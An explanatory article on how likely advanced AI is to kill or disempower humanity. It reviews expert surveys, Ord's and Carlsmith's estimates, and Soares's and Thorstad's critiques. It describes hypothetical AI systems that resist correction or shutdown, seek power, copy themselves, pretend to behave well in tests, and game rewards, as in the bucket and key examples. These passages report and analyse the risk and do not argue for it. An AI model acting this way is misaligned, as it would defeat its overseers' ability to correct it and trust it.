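# How likely is it that advanced AI will kill or disempower humanity? Expert estimates and the UK government's assessment

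## What the estimates measure

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Since 2012, pollsters, forecasting groups and journalists have asked AI researchers, forecasters and people who build AI how likely they think this is. Their answers range from near zero to near certainty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The government's scientific advisers gave no number in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), but wrote that the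 evidence was too thin to rule the danger out and that many experts thought it highly unlikely.

The researchers' 5% and Irving's 50% are estimates of different outcomes. The researchers' question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, while Irving was writing only about death. Using the same definition for both would therefore widen the gap, though with other pairs of estimates it would narrow it.

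### The outcomes

Extinction means the death of every human being. Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future, whether or not people survive. If people do survive, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts them as disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. This could be true even if they were numerous and rich. Handing much of their work to machines would not count as disempowerment if people could still take the decisions back.

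An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, including disempowerment. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for a smaller disaster that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. A war that killed a billion people would be catastrophic in this sense, but not existential if the survivors rebuilt.

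Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares official definitions, which set different thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many governments back, requires systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that its developer failed to shut down for an afternoon might meet the European definition but would fall well short of the report's. Loss of control is also different from extinction. People might regain control at great expense, and an AI system under perfect control could still help someone kill a great many people.

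"X-risk" is short for existential risk, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction by AI. "P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and people often give one without a definition or a date. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The British advisers of 2023 had their own definition, "human extinction or societal collapse", which includes a collapse from which people might recover but seems to leave out a comfortable, orderly world in which humans no longer decide anything.

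### The routes people have in mind

Most of the estimates are based on some scenario for how AI would kill or disempower humanity. Grey and Segerie sort these scenarios by cause into misalignment, misuse and what they call systemic risks.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Developers shape a modern system's goals by rewarding some outputs during training and discouraging others, rather than by writing the goals out. The system may therefore learn a goal that only happened to coincide with the reward. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

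This is harmless in a game. The worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, because either would stop it from reaching that goal, and it might be clever enough to succeed. Some people expect such systems to arrive quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Some sceptics doubt that anyone will build superintelligence, and others expect people to notice a wrong goal and fix it.

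An AI system doesn't need a wrong goal to be deliberately misused. It only has to do what its user asks, such as create a new pathogen or attack a power grid. Causing extinction this way is hard, since the weapon would have to reach everybody, including people on remote islands. So someone who worries mainly about misuse may give a high probability of catastrophe and a low probability of extinction.

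*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humanity could lose power without an attack or a rogue machine. Governments and firms have had to take some account of ordinary people because they needed their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each firm or ministry has its own good reason to hand a little more over to it, and institutions respond less to people as they need them less. On this argument, the result could be an existential catastrophe even without any one transformative advance in AI. Such a catastrophe might kill nobody, in which case an estimate of extinction alone would not count it.

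### A degree of belief

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI can't be based on past frequencies, the way an insurer bases the chance of a burglary on a count of past burglaries. Humanity has never encountered a superintelligence. There could be no record of human extinctions either, because anyone alive to check would find that none had happened, however dangerous the past had been.

A figure like 5% is therefore a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. The textbook way to define it is with a bet. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 5% should pay up to £5, and no more, for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. A bet on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings, but one can still ask whether a person thinks extinction by AI is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 5 red balls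 and 95 white ones.

Subjective probabilities must still follow the rules of probability. For example, extinction cannot be more likely than existential catastrophe, which includes it. Forecasts of repeated events can also be checked against outcomes. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, her forecasts deserve some trust. A forecast of an event that can happen only once, such as extinction, cannot be checked this way. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 50%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 95% chance and the second gave it 50%, so the outcome favours the first estimate by less than two to one, which is weak evidence after a wait of more than seventy years.

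An estimate can be judged only indirectly, by how well the person's reasoning holds up, what present AI systems do, and how well the person forecasts other things. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, AI researchers are not unusually skilled at forecasting. They call the researchers' answers educated guesses, but consider them useful because the researchers know the technology.

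Irving says of his own 50% estimate, "I'm not claiming precision." It reflects several basic unsettled disputes, and progress on one of them could change it a lot. Further study would not change the 50% for a fair coin, because that figure rests on solid knowledge of coins. Rough estimates can still matter to a decision. Gowers, who joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried to be, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is one thousandth of a world population of over eight billion.

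### Why two figures may not compare

Two people can give different estimates because they disagree about AI or, even if they agree, because their questions specify different outcomes, time horizons or conditions. Different groups can also give very different answers to the same question.

The estimates cover different outcomes. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and a further 10% to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. She would answer 5% if Gowers asked for her x-risk, and 15% if Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Her p(doom) could be either figure. According to Axios, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", a phrase that doesn't specify how many people die or whether the damage is permanent.

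The period an estimate covers matters as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about the next 100 years and others without specifying a period. If the risk were constant, 10% per decade would compound to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and 5% over a century would be only about 0.5% per decade.

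However, a constant danger is a poor model here. If the danger peaks when superintelligence arrives, two people can agree on the total risk but disagree about the coming decade. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years will put most of the risk in that decade, while someone who expects it in 2080 will put almost none there.

A conditional estimate is the probability of an event assuming that something else happens first. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 25% chance of existential catastrophe if they do. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, her overall estimate is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. She could say 25% in one interview and 10% in the next without changing her mind. One question in the 2023 survey was conditional in this way. Researchers had to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than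 human workers, and then say how good or bad the results would be.

An estimate's assumptions about politics are easier to miss. Someone may think the chance is 50% if development continues as it is now, but 10% overall, because she expects governments to intervene. Irving writes that human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, so his 50% presumably averages over wise and foolish choices.

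The choice of respondents can affect the estimate more than all of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The attendees had chosen to come, so they were not a representative sample of any wider group. But the Harvard question also included the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, asked people to tick a range instead of writing a number, and came more than two years later, after considerable progress in AI. It is not known how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

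Respondents may also have learned their answers from one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey question to 241 AI models. The median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what is in their training data, including published expert polls. Human experts read these polls too, and agreement among those who have is weaker evidence that their estimates are right.

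### Median and mean

Suppose ten people answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is the middle of the list. With ten answers, that is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, 163 ÷ 10, or 16.3%.

The median doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are. It would still be 5% if the 80 were 100, or if the 20, the 40 and the 80 were all 10. This is useful if the highest answers come from people who misread the question or wanted to make a point, but misleading if they come from the people who have thought hardest about it. The mean, 16.3%, depends heavily on the highest answers. Two people supply 120 of the 163 points, which makes the mean higher than seven of the ten answers. Without the 80, it would drop to 9.2%.

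The mean, 16.3%, is still the probability someone should hold if they have no idea whom to believe and give each of the ten estimates an equal chance of being right. Weighting them equally is a strong assumption, but quoting the median does not avoid the problem of whom to trust. Neither figure shows that two of the ten people saw no danger at all while another thought disaster very likely. A newspaper could also accurately report that four of the ten experts see at least a 10% chance of disaster.

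The real answers are distributed in a similar way. The 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

### Who speaks for the British government

Officials write an assessment by consulting experts, weighing their views and agreeing on wording, rather than by averaging individual answers, so it matters which office wrote it and whether ministers endorse it. The Government Office for Science, which gives scientific advice to the prime minister and cabinet, wrote the 2023 paper after consulting more than 50 experts, and marked it as "not a statement of government policy". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is the ministry responsible for AI. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates planning for emergencies, including the National Risk Register, the public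 version of the government's classified assessment of emergencies that could affect the country. The AISI, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the science ministry, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* notes. Irving's 50% is his own estimate, which he published after leaving the institute.

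## The first polls and the first reasoned estimates, 2012 to 2021

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, published an early poll on the subject in 1973. He asked computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not ask for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did ask for them in their own poll, and they mention Michie's in their report, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

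### The poll of 2012 and 2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford University at the time, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

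| Group | Replies | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |
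| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% |

The overall 18% is a conditional estimate with no date. It is also a mean, so a few very high answers may have raised it, and Müller and Bostrom give no median for this question.

The result also depends heavily on who replied. The Oxford conferences attracted people who wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence. These attendees received a fifth of the invitations but sent 42% of the replies, and they were the most worried group. Weighting the four groups equally would give a mean of 14%, and counting only the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors would give about 7%. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so those respondents knew who was asking. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence.

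Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all previous work in the field. If many others stayed away for this reason, the poll overstated the worry among experts. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, but compared only the dates by which these people expected human-level machines, not their views on catastrophe. They say the poll aimed to gauge perceptions rather than make well-founded predictions.

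### The first AI Impacts survey

Three years later, a team led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts drew a much better sample. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, which made it harder for people with strong views to select themselves. Respondents had on average spent fewer years in the field than non-respondents (8.6 against 11.1) and had fewer citations, though Grace and colleagues consider the differences small.

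The definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter this time, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again assumed that this would happen and divided their probability among five outcomes. The median answer was 5% for "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", 10% for bad, 20% for neutral, 25% for good and 20% for extremely good. The five medians add up to only 80% because each comes from a separate set of answers.

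The 18% and 5% from the two polls are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure is a mean, the later one is a median, and the polls asked about different outcomes. The later poll gave extinction only as an example ("e.g., human extinction"), so a respondent who feared a permanent dictatorship could reasonably have put it in the same category. AI Impacts kept the question in its later surveys, so the 5% became a baseline.

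The survey's forecasts also varied with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, which is almost the same event, and the 50% point was 122 years away. The gap concerns dates rather than catastrophe, but it suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast. A third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when such machines might arrive.

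### The argument that the researchers were judging

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked respondents about an extract from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought that working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

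*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a fuller version of the argument. It begins with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary independently. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He argues that even a machine that is extremely intelligent in this sense could in principle have almost any goal. For example, its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular beach.

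The next step is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things are useful to an agent for achieving almost any final goal, so Bostrom concludes that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". One is survival, because the sand-counting machine will count more sand next year if it is still running, even if it doesn't value its own existence. Another is keeping its goal, because if someone reprogrammed the machine to count seashells, it would stop counting sand. Energy, money and computing power are also useful for nearly any goal.

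A machine with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, and a capable enough one might succeed. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Such a machine would be working against the people trying to contain it. It could earn money, copy itself to other computers or pay people to do things for it. It could also harm humans without hating them, and only where they were in the way.

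One objection was that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and fully understanding them would motivate anyone, a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand them. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing but would not make it start trying to win.

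A stronger objection is that the orthogonality thesis is true but reveals little about real machines. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, points out that the thesis concerns what is possible "in principle". Developers choose how to train an AI system, and they test it and discard versions that behave badly, so its goals will not be picked at random from all possible goals. In practice, high intelligence and acceptable goals might usually go together. Bostrom answered that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. In 2012 there was little evidence for or against this engineering claim.

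The objection limits what the argument can establish alone, but doesn't refute it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the argument the Problem of Power-Seeking and state its conclusion as conditional on certain assumptions. To turn that conclusion into a probability, someone has to judge how likely the assumptions are.

### Toby Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, published such a judgement in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated a chance of about one in ten that "unaligned artificial intelligence" would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. His estimate for all causes together was one in six, and he gave nuclear war and climate change about one in 1,000 each.

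Ord says that, very roughly, he started from the overall view of experts that there is about an even chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If that happens, he argues, it should not be surprising if such systems end up in charge of the future instead of humanity. His total of one in ten then implies about a one in five chance that such AI leads to catastrophe. The even chance is consistent with the 2016 survey, in which the combined forecasts reached 50% after 45 years on one wording and after 122 years on the other. The one in five is Ord's own assessment of how hard it will be to give such systems the right goals, and has no comparable source.

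Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) questions whether anyone can be even that precise on such a topic. It also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned" covers. He focuses on an AI system seizing control, but also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI as threats, without estimating either separately. If the one in ten excludes them, his total for AI should be higher.

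Ord thought a sceptic who put the risk at 1% was not very far from his own 10%. Moving from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 10% (1 to 9) takes evidence that is eleven times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That is a lot of evidence, but people change their minds by this much about ordinary matters. He also thought either figure would make the risk a global priority.

### Carlsmith's six premises

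Ord's one in five is a single judgement, so a reader who disagrees with it has few specific claims to dispute. In April 2021, Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, divided the judgement into six premises and gave each a probability. His argument concerns AI systems that combine three abilities. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

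The short labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the argument. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
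| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
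| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for possibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. A reader who is certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 would use 100%, which raises the final product to 7.9%.

He gives incentives 80% because planning and an understanding of the world seem useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. He uses "incentive" in a special sense. If people want tables and the only ones anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work, and that nothing in them will plan in the relevant sense.

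The 40% for alignment difficulty is the hardest to interpret. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, especially with methods that select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. But developers may only need a system to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He thinks that penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. However, a system might behave well in tests because it is pretending, or a company under pressure from competitors might release a system it had doubts about.

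If alignment proves that difficult, Carlsmith thinks it 65% likely that some systems will do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He doesn't go higher mainly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. If the damage does pass $1 trillion, he thinks it only 40% likely to grow until humanity loses all power. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and a frightening AI disaster might similarly lead to recalls, bans and treaties. If AI were improving very fast, there might be no time for these responses.

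He admits he hasn't thought much about the 95% for catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer of the report, put it at only 50%, partly because he thought AI systems that had escaped correction might have values that were only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones.

The result depends heavily on values that informed people disagree about. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, gave 15% for alignment difficulty and 30% for disempowerment. With those two values and Carlsmith's other four, the result falls from 5.1% to 1.4%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed it, gave 75% and 80%, which would raise the result from 5.1% to 19%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

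In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Doubling the 40% for disempowerment would raise the product to 10.3%. He had said earlier that he was thinking of revising that premise, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world may be unable to stop it. But a higher value for alignment difficulty would have the same effect, as would several smaller changes.

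### Whether a long chain lowers the answer

The best-known criticism of the calculation came from Nate Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, and who co-wrote a 2025 book on the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) praises the report but considers its 5% estimate much too low. He suspects that the figure is due in large part to the structure of the argument.

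People who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each premise a probability of about 50%, an argument with three premises comes out at 12.5% and one with six at about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures.

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises is correct even when the premises depend on each other, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Critics who say that he treats the premises as independent are therefore wrong about the method. But it is hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and to adjust the later probabilities far enough.

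Suppose two premises both depend on whether governments and companies turn out to be competent, which is as likely as not. If they are competent, each premise has a 10% chance of being true. If they are not, each has a 90% chance. The chance that both premises are true is then 41%, the average of 1% and 81%. Multiplying their overall chances, which are 50% each, would give only 25%. Someone who learns that one premise is true should raise their estimate for the other from 50% to 82%, because incompetence now looks much more likely, but few people adjust that much by instinct.

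Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that needs several conditions to hold. In the report, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and survival requires only one of them to fail. Soares gives a reversed example in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares uses these numbers, which are not his own estimates, to show that the same cautious habit can produce a very alarming answer.

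Carlsmith replied that survival clearly doesn't require all three. People might have less than 20 years and still manage, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also thinks that some predictions do require many things to happen and should get a tiny probability, such as being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. In his view, reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide how much it assumes. Soares agreed that some arguments are like this, but did not agree that the case for catastrophe is one of them. The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, reworks Carlsmith's list and makes it a separate precondition that some systems know they are AI and can tell training from actual use.

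Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six. Soares went from three premises to six. He gave the three 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall, and his quick values for the six gave 69%, so doubling the number of steps lowered his answer by eight percentage points. They were more than 70 points apart on the same three premises, so most of their disagreement must be about AI and how people will respond to it.

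Much of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith concerns warning shots, which are accidents bad enough to frighten people but not to kill everyone. Soares doubted there would be many, because he expected AI systems to pass quickly from being unable to do a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone. He also expected humanity to waste any warning it got. As an example, he cited the coronavirus pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars but which he predicted would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI system that killed 50 million people would provoke bans and perhaps threats of war. Resolving their dispute over multiplication would not show which of them is right about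 warning shots.

Another reason to treat 5% as a minimum is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises were false. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, but Soares thinks they matter more.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, though he later thought the figure should be nearer 4%. The two estimates are close, but because both use the same premises, their agreement doesn't show whether those premises are the right ones. Such close agreement was also not typical. The twelve people whose reviews Open Philanthropy published gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%,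 with a median of about 3%.

### Whether the premises have enough support

The 0.00002% estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad. He gave a 75% probability that such systems would be possible by 2070, but only 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. His estimate is so low because he rejects the underlying argument, and no correction for the number of steps in that argument could bring it close to Carlsmith's.

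Thorstad has since explained his reasons in detail. He thinks Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates two claims: that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them, and that many agents will therefore pursue power. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds no good argument that a wide range of them would.

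This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone. It is weaker against Carlsmith, whose premise is that *some* of the systems in use will seek power in harmful ways. If companies deploy thousands of different systems and a handful would rob banks, the good behaviour of the rest prevents harm only if they or their users can stop the handful. Carlsmith also treats the failure to instil scruples in these systems as a possibility, not a consequence of intelligence.

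Thorstad also argues that training is unlikely to go wrong badly enough to give a system a goal that would justify disempowering everyone. There are many examples of smaller failures. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that more capable systems will also pick up goals their developers did not intend. But the known examples mostly involve very simple systems, and none comes close to a goal that extreme. He expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to make fewer such errors.

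Thorstad illustrated this with Russell's story of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would consider doing the same if it were such a system with that sole aim. It answered that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

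The answer counts against Russell's story, in which the machine follows a crude instruction literally, but it is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do. Bostrom assumed only that the machine might not share people's goals, not that it would misunderstand them. Thorstad observes that a system bent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to say so, and a system hiding bad goals would have given him the same reply as one with good goals.

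## Surveys of thousands of AI researchers, from 2022

The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed widely, but such a small, invited group can't show how common each view is among AI researchers. AI Impacts has tried to find out by repeating its 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. It had not published the 2024 results by June 2026, though its *FAQ* on the survey's methods had described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. The newest published answers are therefore from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

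### Who took part

In the summer of 2022, Grace and colleagues surveyed a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied (17%). In October 2023 they invited everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at either conference or at four other leading venues. About 18,500 people received the invitation and 2,778 replied (15%), making this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the full group, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain changes between the two surveys.

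The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues first offered $50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another. They then offered $50 to everyone because the paid group replied much more often. The survey took about 16 minutes.

### The questions and the answers

Most respondents in 2023 answered two questions about the worst outcomes. The first was the general question from 2016 about the long-run results of high-level machine intelligence. The worst of its five outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

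At the end of the survey they also got one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half the respondents were asked what probability they put on "future AI advances" causing this, and about a quarter were asked the same question with the time limit "within the next 100 years". The remaining quarter or so were asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. In 2022 there was no version with a time limit.

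| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question: "extremely bad" outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, next 100 years | none | none | 655 | 5% | 41% |

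The medians are low, but between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Between the two surveys, the combined forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but concern about the outcome did not grow. On the general question, the median stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Some of this fall may be due to a change in who stayed to answer, because 27% of the 2022 respondents left before the end, compared with 5% in 2023.

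The 5% figure is also less consistent across surveys than the AI Impacts results alone suggest. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the same two conferences, and the respondents' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

In 2023, the mean probability was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome on the general question, but 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment on the first direct question, although nearly everyone who answered the direct question had also answered the general one. This is puzzling because "extremely bad" covers extinction, disempowerment and anything else as terrible, and the general question tells respondents to assume that very capable machines will exist. Unless they expected weaker AI to do the damage, they should have given the "extremely bad" outcome at least as high a probability. The format probably explains much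 of the gap. Someone who divides 100 points among five outcomes has to leave room for the other four, while someone who answers a direct question is asked only about the catastrophe. It isn't obvious which format gets closer to what people believe.

Other answers are relevant to the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each one in 2043. Only one trait, "take actions to attain power", had a median answer below 50%. Carlsmith's argument depends on systems that do this. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of first overtaking them, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most researchers therefore did not expect the very fast jump that made Soares doubt there would be many warning shots.

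### The 2022 anomaly

In 2022, the surveyed researchers' median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and a 10% chance of the same outcomes from a failure to control AI. These estimates cannot both be right, because the first already includes outcomes caused by a failure to control AI.

Each person answered only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Two random groups of about 150 people will differ a little by chance, and rounding can make a small difference look large. People giving a small probability tend to choose 1%, 5% or 10% rather than 7%. Suppose 49 people in 100 answer 10% or more and the next 20 all answer 5%. The median is then 5%. If two of those 20 had answered 10% instead, the median would double to 10%.

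Chance and rounding are enough to explain the 2022 result, in which the share of respondents giving at least 10% was just below half on the broad question and just above half on the narrow one. If exactly half of all researchers would give at least 10% on either question, each sample would be as likely to fall just below half as just above it, and this combination would occur about a quarter of the time.

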